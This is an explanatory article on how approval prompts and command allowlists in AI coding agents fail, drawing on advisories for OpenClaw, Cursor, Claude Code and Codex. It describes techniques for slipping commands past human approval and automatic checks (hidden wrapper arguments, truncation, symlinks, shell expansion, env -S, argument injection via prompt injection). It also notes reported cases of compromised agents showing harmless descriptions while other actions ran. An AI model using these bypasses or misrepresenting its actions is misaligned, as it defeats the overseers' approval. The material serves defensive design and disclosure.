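In CVE-2026-26325, OpenClaw checked `rawCommand` but ran `command`, without making sure that they matched. A request could therefore look like this:

```json
{
  "command": ["date"],
  "rawCommand": "echo hello"
}
```

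GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw Node host system.run rawCommand/command mismatch can bypass allowlist/approvals* (2026) describes a mismatch that let OpenClaw run `date` without asking for approval if the allowlist permitted `echo hello`. It affected only installations that used a node host with an allowlist and asked for approval when a command wasn't on it. The default configuration was not affected.

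After the fix, the gateway and the node host each reject a request if its two fields disagree, so the node host doesn't have to rely on the gateway's check.

But to compare the fields, OpenClaw needed a rule for what text a given argv should produce. For commands that start a shell, the rule left out part of the argv, so a request could pass the new check and still mislead the person reading the prompt.

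### Arguments missing from the prompt

A shell wrapper is a command that starts a shell and gives it another command as text. For `sh -c 'echo hello'`, OpenClaw's prompt showed only `echo hello`. This is easier to read, and the `sh -c` part usually doesn't matter. However, a wrapper can also contain strings after the inner command, and the inner command can use them:

```text
argv[0]: sh
argv[1]: -c
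argv[2]: echo "$1"
argv[3]: sh
argv[4]: hello
```

The shell replaces `$1` with the last string, so this prints "hello". A prompt that showed only `echo "$1"` would leave out "hello". The inner command can also run a program named in one of the later strings, and the prompt would then not show which program runs. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's system.run shell-wrapper positional argv carriers could execute hidden commands* (2026) describes this flaw, also listed as CVE-2026-32052.

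OpenClaw now shows the full argv whenever a wrapper contains such strings or changes environment variables, which can affect what the shell does. In both cases, it rejects a `rawCommand` that contains only the inner command. The fix also covers OpenClaw's companion app for macOS. Miggo, a security company that analysed the code, found that the app had displayed whatever text it received. The app now compares that text with the argv.

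OpenClaw had fixed a similar flaw on Windows shortly before. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw has Windows system.run approval mismatch on cmd.exe /c trailing arguments* (2026), `cmd.exe` could run extra arguments that appeared neither in the prompt nor in the audit log, so reading the log afterwards would not have revealed them. The developers fixed this by using the same code to check requests, match approvals and write the log. This is a good design because it keeps the three steps consistent, but if the shared code mishandles a command, all three will be wrong.

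### Spaces and wrappers

OpenClaw also removed spaces from the ends of strings before displaying them. On Linux and macOS, a file name can end in a space, so one folder can contain a program named `greet` and another named `greet` followed by a space. The approval prompt for the second program would have shown the name of the first.

GitHub Advisory Database's *system.run approval identity mismatch could execute a different binary than displayed* (2026) explains that OpenClaw used the same trimmed text to identify what a person had approved. Permission for one program could therefore count as permission for another with the same trimmed text. Removing a zero-width space from only the displayed command causes the same confusion. GitLab Advisory Database's *system.run approval identity mismatch could execute a different binary than displayed* (2026) lists the flaw as CVE-2026-32065.

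The prompt needs to keep the space and put quotation marks around the name, as in `"./greet "`, because a space at the end of a line is invisible without them.

After these fixes, OpenClaw still showed only the inner command for ordinary wrappers with nothing after it. CVE-2026-32971 showed why this was unsafe. In the advisory's example, the prompt shows `jq --version`, which prints the version number of a program for working with JSON. The command that runs is:

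```text
./env sh -c 'jq --version'
```

`env` is a standard program that starts other programs, and OpenClaw recognised it by the last part of its path. But `./env` refers to a file named `env` in the current folder, and that file could be any program. GitHub Advisory Database's *Node-host approvals could show misleading shell payloads instead of the executed argv* (2026) explains that an attacker who could put a file there and trigger a command of this form could run their own program once someone approved `jq --version`.

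OpenClaw's *fix(security): bind system.run approvals to exact argv text* makes the full argv the main text of the approval prompt. In the Discord prompt, `./env sh -c "jq --version"` appears under the heading "Command", and the more readable `jq --version` appears below it as "Shell Preview".

The person still has to notice the `./` and know why it matters. Someone who doesn't may approve the command with the same wrong expectation as before, even though the prompt now shows exactly what will run. Showing the program's full path would make the difference easier to notice.

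The number of advisories is a poor measure of how OpenClaw compares with other tools. One person, tdjackey, is credited with finding four of the seven flaws, so the list partly reflects how closely that person looked. Other agents may have similar flaws that nobody has looked for or published.

### A safety step that changed the command

CVE-2026-29608 affected only version 2026.3.1, and it came from a step meant to make approvals safer. The step replaced the program's name in the argv with its full path, which can prevent a different program of the same name from running. When a command started with `env`, the step looked past `env` to find the shell, but then put the shell's path in the place of `env`. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's Node system.run approval hardening wrapper semantic drift* (2026) gives this example:

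| Position | Original argv | Rewritten argv |
|---|---|---|
| `argv[0]` | `env` | `/bin/sh` |
| `argv[1]` | `sh` | `sh` |
| `argv[2]` | `-c` | `-c` |
| `argv[3]` | `echo SAFE` | `echo SAFE` |

In the original, `env` starts `sh`, which runs `echo SAFE`. In the rewritten version, the shell starts directly and treats the leftover `sh` as a script name. If the working directory contained a file named `sh`, the shell ran that file instead of `echo SAFE`, although the prompt still showed `echo SAFE`. Without such a file, the command would have failed.

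The next release fixed this, and OpenClaw's tests now check that the step leaves the argv of such a command unchanged. If OpenClaw had created the prompt's text from the rewritten argv, the text would have begun with `/bin/sh sh`, and anyone who knows the shell would have noticed the error more easily. A tool should therefore create the prompt's text after every step that can change the command.

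### Commands that are too long to show

Approval prompts often have limited space, especially in chat messages. In CVE-2026-53829, OpenClaw shortened very long commands in the prompt but ran the full command once it was approved, so a person could approve a harmless beginning and also permit whatever came after it. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53829* notes that the approver had no indication that anything followed.

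VulnCheck's *Command Truncation in Exec Approval Display* (2026) rates the flaw 8.5 out of 10 under CVSS 4.0. An attacker needed an account that could send requests to OpenClaw, and someone had to approve the command. In June 2026, CISA's assessment in the same record listed no known exploitation.

The earlier fix for wrappers ensured that the prompt used the right text, but it did not help here because it kept the Discord code's 1,000-character limit for the command. The full argv is longer than the inner command, so some commands that fit within the limit before the fix would have exceeded it afterward.

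Shortening a command in an approval prompt is riskier than shortening most text because a shell accepts several commands on one line, and the last may have nothing to do with the first. With a note such as "300 characters omitted", people know that something is missing but can't judge it. Showing the beginning and the end still hides the middle. The safest rule is to allow approval only if the prompt can show the whole command, perhaps across several messages.

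A tool could instead ask the model to put a long command in a script. The prompt would then be short, but it would show only something like `bash script.sh`, so the person would have to open the script to learn what it does.

For people who couldn't update OpenClaw immediately, the advisory text reproduced by Miggo recommended not approving unusually long commands and letting only trusted people approve commands.

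Users have reported incomplete prompts in other agents too. In *Approval only showing start of command*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user of the coding agent Codex on macOS described testing two commands joined by `&&`, which runs the second if the first succeeds. The first activated a Python environment, and the second was an `echo`. The user said the approval prompt and the display of the finished command both left out the `echo`, but its text appeared in the output.

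An AI support agent at OpenAI told the user that this was a known limitation and advised against approving commands that weren't fully visible. That advice is hard to follow here because the displayed text ended with a complete command and looked finished. The user discovered the problem only by testing for it.

*Empty command in assistant interface*, a report by a Cursor user, describes an approval prompt in version 2.4.31 that showed the "Run" and "Skip" buttons beside an empty field instead of a command. A reply on Cursor's forum said this was a known issue, with similar reports from several versions and platforms. An empty field is less deceptive than a shortened command because the person can see that something is wrong, although someone in a hurry may still press "Run".

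These are individual users' accounts, so they are weaker evidence than the OpenClaw advisories and don't show how often the problems occurred. Neither user described an attack.

### Approval messages in chat services

OpenClaw can forward approval prompts to services such as Slack, Telegram and Discord, where a person answers with `/approve`. Because the prompt is then a chat message, the service may treat characters in the command awaiting approval as formatting.

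At first, OpenClaw put the command into the approval message as ordinary text. A service that follows the usual markdown rules would have shown `python __main__.py` as `python main.py`. The same change can affect a command that a person copies from a chat page, but in an approval prompt the person reads the altered command while the original one runs.

OpenClaw's *Exec approvals: render forwarded commands in monospace* changed this. The message now shows a simple command as inline code, and puts a command that contains a line break or a backtick in a fenced block. But the command may contain a fence of its own. This one prints three lines of text:

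````text
cat <<'EOF'
```
All tests passed.
```
EOF
````

If the message put three backticks above and below this command, the first line of backticks inside the command would close the block, so the box would contain only `cat <<'EOF'`. "All tests passed." would appear below it as ordinary text, and a reader could easily mistake it for a statement by OpenClaw. The `EOF` would appear in a second box.

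The message therefore needs a fence longer than any run of backticks in the command. If the longest run has r backticks, the length of the fence should be:

```text
max(3, r + 1)
```

CommonMark requires a fence of at least three backticks, and a run of r backticks is too short to close a fence of r + 1. OpenClaw's code gets the same result without measuring runs, by starting with three backticks and adding one at a time until the command no longer contains the fence.

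OpenClaw's test for this rule uses a command with two runs of three backticks and expects a fence of four:

`````text
Command:
````
echo ```danger```
````
`````

The longer-fence rule works only if the chat service also compares fence lengths. Some Markdown renderers instead end a block at the next three backticks, wherever they are.

OpenClaw's separate prompt for Discord instead always uses a three-backtick fence and inserts a zero-width space before every backtick in the command, so the command can't contain three in a row. This doesn't depend on how the service compares fences, but it adds invisible characters to the displayed text. If someone copies a command with backticks from the prompt to test it elsewhere, they get a slightly different command from the one waiting to run. The longer fence is better where the service supports it because it leaves the command unchanged.

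The change to forwarded messages also left the working directory as ordinary text, so a service that renders markdown could show a folder named `__tests__` as `tests` in bold. Anything in a prompt that affects what the command does, including the working directory, needs the same protection as the command.

### Summaries written by the model

Some tools show a description written by the model, such as "List the Python files" for `ls *.py`. Many people would find this easier to understand than the command, and it can reveal that the model has misunderstood a request.

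A model writing the description in an approval prompt can write anything, whatever the argv contains. Fixed rules produced OpenClaw's shortened text from the argv, so developers could find the missing part and correct the rule, but a model's summary has no such rule to correct. Weng cites published demonstrations in which a compromised agent showed a harmless description while a different action ran.

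A tool can keep the benefit of a summary by showing the exact command first and the summary below it, labeled as written by the model. OpenClaw's "Shell Preview" is similar, except that its preview comes from the command itself. This layout doesn't protect people who read only the summary, and those who can't read shell commands have little else to rely on. For them, a description that a separate program generates from the argv would be safer, even if it were less fluent.

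### GhostApproval: a correct name for the wrong file

A prompt can also mislead when its text exactly matches the requested action. In July 2026, Wiz's *GhostApproval* described a flaw involving symbolic links, folder entries that point to another file. If `notes.txt` is a link to `diary.txt`, a program that writes to `notes.txt` normally changes `diary.txt`.

Wiz, a security company, tested six coding assistants with a project in which an apparent settings file was a link to a sensitive file outside the project. The project included instructions for the assistant to edit the settings. In several assistants, the approval prompt named the link but not the file it pointed to. A user who approved what seemed to be a small local change could give an attacker control of their computer.

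Some of the assistants had a more basic problem, because they changed the file before asking or didn't ask at all:

| Assistant | What the person saw | Status on 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An "Undo" button after the change | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 (CVE-2026-12958) |
| Augment | No prompt | Report acknowledged, no fix announced |
| Claude Code | A prompt naming the link | Report rejected, but newer versions show a warning |
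| Cursor | A proposed edit naming the link | Fixed in 3.0 (CVE-2026-50549) |
| Google Antigravity | A prompt naming the link | Fixed in 1.19.6 |
| Windsurf | "Accept" and "Reject" buttons after the change | Report acknowledged, no fix announced |

Windsurf's button labels are misleading. The file has already changed by the time the user can respond, although "Accept" suggests that nothing has happened yet. Pressing "Reject" can restore the file, but it can't undo anything else that happened in the meantime.

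In Wiz's test of Claude Code, the model identified the real file in its reasoning, but the approval prompt mentioned only the link. The reasoning and the prompt are separate outputs, so information in one doesn't automatically appear in the other. A tool shouldn't depend on the model to identify a link's target, because it can look up the target through the operating system.

OpenClaw's remedy of showing the exact argv would not have prevented GhostApproval. The prompt showed the same file name that the assistant used, so comparing the two strings would have found no difference. The missing information was which real file that name led to, and finding it required checking the file system. Wiz recommends finding the real file before showing the prompt, warning clearly if it is outside the project, and writing nothing until the user approves.

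### Is a misleading prompt a vulnerability?

Vendors disagree about whether they have to treat such prompts as security flaws. Anthropic told Wiz in February 2026 that the Claude Code case was outside its threat model, the set of attacks a product should resist, because the user had confirmed that they trusted the folder when they started Claude Code there and had then approved the edit. On this view, the important decision is whether to trust the folder, and the user had already made it.

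Wiz replied that consent requires accurate information. A person who sees the name of a settings file can't make a meaningful decision about a sensitive file somewhere else. Wiz also argued that most of the vendors had treated the problem as a vulnerability and fixed it, but only three of the six had a fix by then. Wiz listed Augment and Windsurf as still working on theirs.

The dispute is narrower in practice than these positions suggest, because Claude Code now warns about links. Anthropic told Wiz on 7 July that the warning had been in the product since version 2.1.32, released on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report. It said the warning came from its own security review. But Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 for its Claude Code finding, so perhaps the original warning didn't cover the case Wiz tested. Wiz confirms that versions from 2.1.173 onwards show a warning.

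Other vendors have reasoned similarly to Anthropic. According to Weng, those who received the earlier reports of forged descriptions also considered them outside their threat models. OpenAI's support agent described the shortened Codex prompt as a user interface problem, which also kept it out of the security category.

OpenClaw's developers took a different position: their advisory on trimmed spaces treats the flaw as a vulnerability because it "breaks the operator approval boundary itself". Yet their documentation describes approvals as a way to reduce accidental execution, and warns that they don't separate one user's permissions from another's. OpenClaw also doesn't promise to protect people who share a gateway from each other. Developers can therefore limit what they promise about approvals and still accept responsibility for showing the right command.

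Approval prompts that show a different command from the one executed fall under an established category of software weakness, CWE-451, "User Interface (UI) Misrepresentation of Critical Information". VulnCheck's record of the OpenClaw truncation flaw and Wiz's report both use this category.

Anthropic's argument from trust in the folder is the weaker of its two reasons. If trusting a folder meant approving every later action in it, Claude Code would not need to ask before editing a file there. People also often have to open a project before they can decide whether it is safe. The argument from the second approval is stronger in general, because a person bears some responsibility for what they approve, but it fails when the prompt doesn't show the fact the decision depends on.

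Still, the vendors are reasonably concerned about where their responsibility would end, because no prompt can describe every consequence of a command. If someone approves `bash safe.sh` without reading the script, its contents may surprise them, and it would be unreasonable to call every such surprise a flaw in the tool.

A workable standard distinguishes what the tool is about to do from what may happen as a result. The tool has the exact argv and can find the file behind a link, so leaving either out of the prompt is a fault in the tool. Predicting everything a script will do is much harder, and a prompt with a notice that the script wasn't checked is incomplete but not misleading. By this standard, all the OpenClaw flaws and the link cases in GhostApproval are vulnerabilities. A model's inaccurate summary is also a vulnerability if the prompt shows nothing else.

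The classification affects what users are told. When a vendor accepts a report as a vulnerability, it usually publishes an advisory with the affected versions and the first safe one, as OpenClaw did. The Codex user was advised to be careful with a prompt that had already hidden half of a command, and received no version number or date for a fix.

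## Automatic checks that read a command differently from the shell

Many agents let users skip approval prompts for routine commands by keeping an allowlist of commands that a tool may run without asking. A program then checks each command in place of a person, and it too can misread the command. If the program parses the text and finds only permitted commands, it passes the text to a shell, which parses it again under fuller rules. If the two parses differ, the shell can run something the user never permitted.

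Nobody reads the command before it runs, so the relevant display is the list of allowed commands in the user's settings. A user who sees only `ls` on that list expects only `ls` to run without a prompt.

### Two readings of `echo "a b"`

The simplest way to divide a command into words is to split it at every space. Bash also splits at spaces, but not inside quotation marks, which it then removes:

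| Program | `argv[0]` | `argv[1]` | `argv[2]` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker that splits at spaces | `echo` | `"a` | `b"` |
| Bash | `echo` | `a b` | None |

The checker counts two arguments, but `echo` receives one. This is harmless because both readings start with `echo`. With `ls "a b"`, a check on which files the command may read would look up `"a` and `b"`, but `ls` would receive `a b`.

Only some disagreements are dangerous. Let C be the set of commands, with their arguments, that the checker finds in a text. Let S be the set that actually runs, and A the set that the user allows. The checker confirms that C ⊆ A (everything in C is also in A), but the user needs S ⊆ A. The check guarantees this if:

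```text
S ⊆ C
```

The checker has to find every command that runs, because any command it misses can run without a prompt. If it finds extra commands, perhaps by mistaking a quoted word for one, the user gets an unnecessary prompt. A checker that uses a list of forbidden commands also has to find everything that runs, because it can't block a command it hasn't found.

### Expansion and chained commands

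Bash expands patterns and variables after the checker has finished. If a folder contains `notes.txt` and a file named `-l`, Bash turns `ls *` into `ls -l notes.txt`, and `ls` treats `-l` as its option for a detailed listing. Other programs have options that delete files or start programs, so Anthropic makes Claude Code ask for approval when a command such as `find` or `sort` contains an unquoted pattern.

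OpenClaw has had this problem more than once. It keeps a list of "safe bins", programs it can run automatically because they should only process text sent to them and not open files. GitLab describes one flaw in which OpenClaw checked arguments before the shell expanded them. GitLab's *OpenClaw's POSIX node system.run safe-bin allowlist could be widened by shell expansion* (July 2026) reports another, in which a value that looked like an ordinary argument could expand into several words and become the name of a file to open. Version 2026.5.18 fixed the second flaw.

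One line can also contain several commands. In `echo hello && date`, a checker that reads only the first word finds `echo` and misses `date`. Claude Code recognises seven separators, including the line break, and requires permission for the command on each side. In command substitution, the shell runs a command written inside another and inserts the output in its place. This works even inside double quotation marks, so a checker can't skip all quoted text.

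The rules also vary between shells. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* warns that Visual Studio Code parses zsh and fish commands with bash's grammar and can miss differences in syntax.

### Built-in commands: Cursor and CVE-2026-22708

Some commands are part of the shell itself. These built-ins include `cd`, which changes the working directory, and `export`, which can set an environment variable, a named value that the shell passes to the programs it starts. A check that looks for programs can miss built-ins, although they can affect later commands:

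```bash
export TZ=UTC
date
```

The first line prints nothing, but it makes `date` show the time in UTC. Other environment variables have stronger effects, such as setting which helper program a tool starts.

MITRE's *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026), which contains Cursor's own description, explains that certain shell built-ins could run without approval even if they weren't on the allowlist. An attacker could use prompt injection to change environment variables and so alter what a trusted command did. The flaw affected people who used Auto-Run Mode with Allowlist mode on, and Cursor fixed it in version 2.3. It scored 7.2 out of 10 under CVSS 4.0, and CISA's January 2026 assessment listed no exploitation.

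In *The Agent Security Paradox*, Lisichkin (2026) traced the flaw to a check on Cursor's servers. The check tested whether each command was an executable program and marked shell built-ins as safe, so built-ins ran even with an empty allowlist. Lisichkin's company, Pillar Security, reported the flaw on 11 August 2025. Cursor called it a "systemic issue" in September and released the fix in January 2026. Cursor now asks for approval when its parser can't classify a command.

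Lisichkin argues that developers should abandon allowlists altogether, because they automatically approve the trusted command that sets off the attack. This overstates the difference that an allowlist makes here. A person asked to approve `date` would probably agree, since nothing in the prompt would show that an earlier command had changed the environment. The stronger evidence against relying on Cursor's allowlist is that researchers kept finding gaps in it:

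| Flaw | What the check missed | Affected versions | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-54131 | Command substitution | Before 1.3 | 1.3 |
| CVE-2025-62354 | Brace expansion, which turns `{a,b}` into `a b` | From 1.3.4 | 2.0 |
| CVE-2026-22708 | Built-in commands | Before 2.3 | 2.3 |

MITRE (2025) notes that the first flaw affected only people who had replaced Cursor's default, which required approval for every terminal command, with an allowlist. HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025) describes the second, which also required an automatic mode and bypassed the "Follow Allowlist" setting.

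### Wrapper programs: OpenClaw and GHSA-796m-2973-wc5q

A wrapper program starts another program named in its arguments. For example, `timeout 30 date` runs `date` and stops it if it takes more than 30 seconds. A checker that allowed every command beginning with `timeout` would allow any program to run. A stricter checker removes the wrapper and checks `date`, but it has to parse each wrapper's arguments the same way the wrapper does.

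OpenClaw's check misinterpreted the wrapper `env`, which also appeared in OpenClaw's misleading approval prompts. The `-S` option of `env` splits one string into several arguments. According to OSV's *OpenClaw has exec allowlist/safeBins policy-runtime mismatch via env -S wrapper interpretation* (2026), the check removed the wrapper to work out which program would run, but OpenClaw could still run the original command, which `env` interpreted differently. The check could therefore approve a harmless program while another one ran.

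The flaw affected the allowlist and safe-bin checks in versions up to 2026.2.22-2, and version 2026.2.23 fixed it. OpenClaw now plans an argv, checks it and runs that same argv. It also blocks automatic approval for wrappers that change a command's meaning, and rejects unrecognised short options for safe bins. The advisory classifies the flaw as CWE-436, "Interpretation Conflict", which covers cases where two programs handle the same input differently.

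The advisory rates the flaw medium, at 5.7, whereas HiddenLayer gave Cursor's brace-expansion flaw 9.8. The scores use different versions of CVSS, but the two organisations also seem to disagree about what an allowlist is for. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25424 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) reproduces the reasoning from a companion advisory on the same `env` option. OpenClaw treats anyone who can send it authenticated requests as trusted, so the allowlist is a safety control for that person rather than a barrier against intruders. That reasoning is weaker when prompt injection is possible, because the trusted person's agent may be following someone else's instructions.

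Claude Code removes a fixed set of wrappers, including `timeout` and `nice`, before it compares a command with the user's rules. It doesn't remove tools such as `devbox`, which set up a development environment and then run a command in it. A rule that allows everything after `devbox run` therefore allows any command, so Anthropic recommends including the inner command in the rule.

### Permitted programs that start others

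A check that parses a command correctly may still approve a harmful one, because many ordinary programs have options that write files or start other programs. Even `date` has an option that sets the computer's clock, although only an administrator can use it. Supplying such an option to a permitted program is called argument injection.

Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* describes attacks on three popular agents. The security company did not name them because their developers were still handling the reports. Each attack took one prompt to run a program of the attacker's choice without approval. Most agents the company had examined ran permitted commands without a shell, so command separators and substitution had no effect. The agents checked the program's name but often not its options.

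One of the three agents allowed a test-running program without restricting its options. The second blocked well-known options for starting programs and asked a person before creating files. The testers found two permitted programs that its filters didn't cover, and used one to write a file and the other to run it. In the third agent, the model supplied only the text to search for and fixed code built the argv, but that code put the text where the search program also accepted options.

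OpenClaw had similar problems in configurations that users had changed. GitLab's *OpenClaw's non-default safeBins sort configuration can bypass intended allowlist approval constraints* (2026) concerns `sort`, which has an option that starts a separate compression program. If a user had added `sort` to the safe bins, that option could start a program that was not on the allowlist. GitLab's *OpenClaw's tools.exec.safeBins generic fallback allowed interpreter-style inline payload execution in allowlist mode* (2026) describes a broader problem, in which OpenClaw applied permissive general rules to any user-added program that it had no specific rules for. An interpreter such as `python3` could then run any code given in its arguments.

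### The study of OpenClaw's advisories

Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, looked for a common cause behind flaws of this kind. In the April version of the study, which first appeared in March 2026, they sorted 470 security advisories filed between 31 January and 15 April by the part of OpenClaw that contained the flaw and by the type of attack. The part that checks commands accounted for 77 of them (16.4%). In the study's earlier snapshot of 190 advisories, from February, it accounted for 46, more than any other part.

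The researchers then compared OpenClaw's code before and after the fixes for three allowlist flaws, all from 22 to 24 February:

| What the check did | Why this was wrong | What the fix does |
|---|---|---|
| Treated a backslash and line break inside double quotation marks as an escaped character | The shell removes both and joins the text on either side | Fails the check if a command contains this sequence |
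| Saved permission for BusyBox, a single program that contains many tools, under its file path | One of those tools is a shell, which can run any command | Finds the tool inside the command, and saves no permission for BusyBox's other tools |
| Compared options with a forbidden list by their exact spelling | GNU programs accept shortened names, such as `ls --recurs` for `ls --recursive` | Expands shortened names first, and rejects unknown or ambiguous ones |

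OpenClaw's developers had treated these as separate bugs. Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that all three came from the same assumption, that a program can identify a command by analysing its text. A command's effect also depends on the shell and on the program that receives the text. They note that the BusyBox fix needed a new module because the existing code could not represent a program that contains others.

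The code comparison is convincing for these three flaws. The researchers extend the explanation to the whole group of 77, but the evidence for that is thinner because they analyse only these three in detail. As with the approval flaws, the counts also reflect how closely people looked. But the expansion flaw that GitLab published in July, after the study period, fits the explanation well.

### Running a command without a shell

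The most direct way to avoid a second parse is to leave out the shell. In Python, for example, a tool can start `echo` with an exact list of strings:

```python
subprocess.run(["echo", "a b"])
```

The checker and the operating system then use the same two strings. A `&&`, dollar sign or asterisk in either string would be ordinary text. Suwansathit and colleagues suggest this method for any command that runs because of an allowlist, and Trail of Bits recommends it too.

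The drawback of running commands without a shell is that people and models often use the shell's features. Without it, `ls *.py` looks for a file literally named `*.py`, and `cd` can't change the directory for later commands. A tool could run simple commands directly and ask for approval whenever a command needs a shell. Wrappers and dangerous options would still be a problem, since `timeout` can start any program whether or not a shell runs it. A permitted program that is itself a shell would also still parse the command a second time.

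### Using one parse for checking and running

When a command has to go through a shell, the tool can parse it once, check the result and build a new command from that result. Putting every word of the new command in single quotes, as in `'echo' 'a b'`, prevents the shell from expanding the words or finding separators in them. OpenClaw's fix for GHSA-796m-2973-wc5q rebuilds the shell command this way from the planned argv.

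The guarantee holds only if nothing changes the command afterwards. In the flaw GitLab published in July, the shell still expanded an argument after the check. Rebuilding a command can also introduce errors. For example, OpenClaw 2026.3.1 replaced `env` with the shell's path and could run the wrong file. Such an error is easier to find in tests than a disagreement between two parsers, because developers can compare the original argv with the rebuilt one.

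### Asking when the parser fails

A checker doesn't have to understand every command if it requests approval for those it can't interpret. OpenAI's *Rules* describes a strict version of this approach in Codex. Users can write rules for which commands may run outside Codex's sandbox, which is the set of limits that the operating system places on a running program. Codex splits a shell script into separate commands only if the script consists of plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. If the script contains a variable, a pattern or a redirection, Codex treats the whole script as one call to bash, so a rule that allows `ls` doesn't cover `ls *.py`.

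Claude Code asks for approval when it can't fully parse a command or when the command is longer than 10,000 characters. But it runs `ls *.py` without asking, because no `ls` option can change a file. This avoids many prompts, but it depends on Anthropic classifying each program's options correctly. Codex's rule is easier to verify but interrupts the user more often.

Neither approach helps when a parser produces a wrong answer without failing. The checker that splits at spaces never fails, and Visual Studio Code's bash parser may accept a command that zsh interprets differently.

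### Restricting the arguments

A rule can cover the arguments as well as the program's name. In Claude Code, a user can allow `git log` without allowing every other `git` command. Codex rules can also name the first few arguments, which must match exactly. If the model puts an option between the program's name and the next word in the rule, the rule doesn't match.

That strictness is safe in a rule that allows a command, because the user just gets a prompt if the rule misses it. If a rule that forbids a command misses it, the command may run. Anthropic gives the example of a rule against `git push` that misses a push with an option before the word `push`, and says that such rules are not a security boundary. A list of complete permitted forms is therefore safer than a list of forbidden options.

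Trail of Bits argues that argument filters are hard to make complete. Blocking every option would make many programs useless, and blocking only the dangerous ones requires knowing what every option can do. Common programs have hundreds of options between them, and the developers of the second agent it tested blocked the well-known ones but missed enough to allow an attack. Anthropic also calls patterns that try to limit arguments "fragile". Its example is a rule meant to restrict downloads to GitHub, which fails to match if the command puts an option before the address or stores the address in a variable.

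Trail of Bits prefers a separate handler for each task, like the third agent's search tool, provided that it keeps the model's text separate from the options. Many programs treat `--` as the end of the options. In the folder with a file named `-l`, `ls -- -l` lists that file instead of turning on the detailed listing. Putting `--` before the model's text would have prevented the attack on the third agent. Trail of Bits considers handlers much better than allowlists but less safe than a sandbox.

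The remedies solve different parts of the problem:

| Remedy | Expansion and chaining | Built-ins | Wrappers | Dangerous options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run argv without a shell | Prevents both | Prevents their use | No effect | No effect |
| Use one parse | Prevents a mismatch if the shell can't expand the words again | No effect unless the rules cover them | Helps with wrappers that the parser understands | No effect |
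| Ask when parsing fails | Helps if the parser detects the difficulty | Helps if the parser can't classify them | Helps with wrappers that it recognises as unsafe | No effect |
| Restrict arguments | No effect | Can limit their arguments | Can limit the inner command | Helps, but is hard to complete |

Running argv directly removes the most causes of mismatch at once, so it is the best starting point for commands that don't need a shell. Restricting the arguments then addresses many of the remaining causes, especially if the allowlist is short.

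Cursor now adds other checks through Auto-review, which has been its recommended default since version 3.6 (May 2026), according to Cursor's *Run Modes*. Commands on the allowlist run immediately, other shell commands run in a sandbox if they can, and a small language model reviews the rest. The model can read a script before deciding whether to let it run, which a check on the command's text can't do. But a command that the allowlist check wrongly accepts reaches neither the sandbox nor the model, so a long allowlist weakens the newer protections too. Cursor's *Agent Security* describes all of these modes as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary", and Microsoft gives a similar warning about automatic approval in Visual Studio Code.

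## Tying the approved command to the executed one

Many misleading approval prompts and failed allowlist checks occur because the tool shows or checks one version of a command and runs another. Developers can fix each case as they find it, as OpenClaw did. They can also prevent most cases at once by building the display from the exact object that will run and refusing to run any other. The idea comes from digital signatures, where a computer can show a person one document and sign another.

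### What You See Is What You Sign

A digital signature is the result of a calculation on the bits of a document and a secret key that belongs to the signer. The signer reads the text that a program draws on the screen, not the bits, so faulty or malicious software could display one contract and sign another. "What You See Is What You Sign", or WYSIWYS, is the requirement that the displayed document and the signed one match. Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen of the security company Cryptomathic coined the term in 1998, according to Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?*

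In *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS* ("what you see is what you sign"), Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues call the phrase "intrinsically wrong" because a signer sees only one of the possible representations of the bits. A similar problem affects commands, since the line `ls my file` can represent either the argv `["ls", "my", "file"]` or `["ls", "my file"]`.

A representation can also change after the person has signed. Kain, Smith and Asokan (2002), in *Digital Signatures and Electronic Documents*, examined documents whose visible contents can change without invalidating the signature. For example, a document that displays the current date will look different tomorrow, although its bits are the same. A command that names a script has a similar weakness, since the script can change while the command stays the same.

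One remedy is to move the display out of software that an attacker might control. Scheibelhofer, in *What You See Is What You Sign*, proposed a trustworthy way to show people the XML (structured text) documents they sign or verify. Some devices for approving bank transfers and cryptocurrency payments have their own screen, which receives the details directly from a protected chip.

Weng applied this approach to agents in June 2026 and identified two complications. A person can read the details of a payment with little decoding, but the effects of an agent's command may be hidden in encoded text or in another program. A compromised agent may also be writing the description in the prompt.

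### Weng's four conditions

Weng's design puts a separate program, the mediator, between the agent and the computer. Every action with significant consequences has to pass through the mediator, which must meet four conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful rendering | The mediator builds the display from the action itself, not from the agent's description | The prompt says "List the Python files" and `date` runs |
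| Faithfulness | The display includes the facts that matter for security, such as network connections, access to passwords and permanent deletion | The prompt shows `bash safe.sh` but not what the script does |
| Trusted path | The agent can't draw over the display or answer the prompt | A script in the page presses the approval button |
| Binding to execution | The approval covers only the action that the person saw | The person approves `echo hi` and the tool runs `date` |

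Structured tool calls make these conditions easier to meet but guarantee none of them.

Since no program can work out every effect of a command, Weng sets a weaker goal for faithfulness. If the mediator can't classify an action, it must label the action as uninspectable or high-risk and ask the person. It must never present a consequential command as safe just because it couldn't classify it.

### Binding an approval to `echo hi`

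Suppose that an agent wants to run `echo hi` in the folder `/tmp`, with an environment variable named `FOO` set to `bar`. OpenClaw's tests use the same values. The mediator can put everything it needs into one record, where `cwd` stands for the current working directory:

```json
{"argv":["echo","hi"],"cwd":"/tmp","env":{"FOO":"bar"}}
```

It then calculates a hash, a short value that works as a fingerprint of the text. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 hexadecimal digits for a text of any length. Changing one character gives a completely different result, and the method's design makes it impractical to find two texts with the same hash. The procedure has five steps:

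1. The mediator writes the record in a fixed form, with the keys in alphabetical order and no optional spaces, so that the same command always produces the same text.
2. It calculates the hash and stores it where the agent can't change it.
3. It builds the approval prompt from the record, showing the command, the folder and the variable.
4. If the person approves, it attaches the approval to the hash.
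5. Just before execution, it makes a new record of what is about to run, calculates its hash and compares the two.

If r is the approved record and r′ is the new one, the command may run only if:

```text
SHA-256(r′) = SHA-256(r)
```

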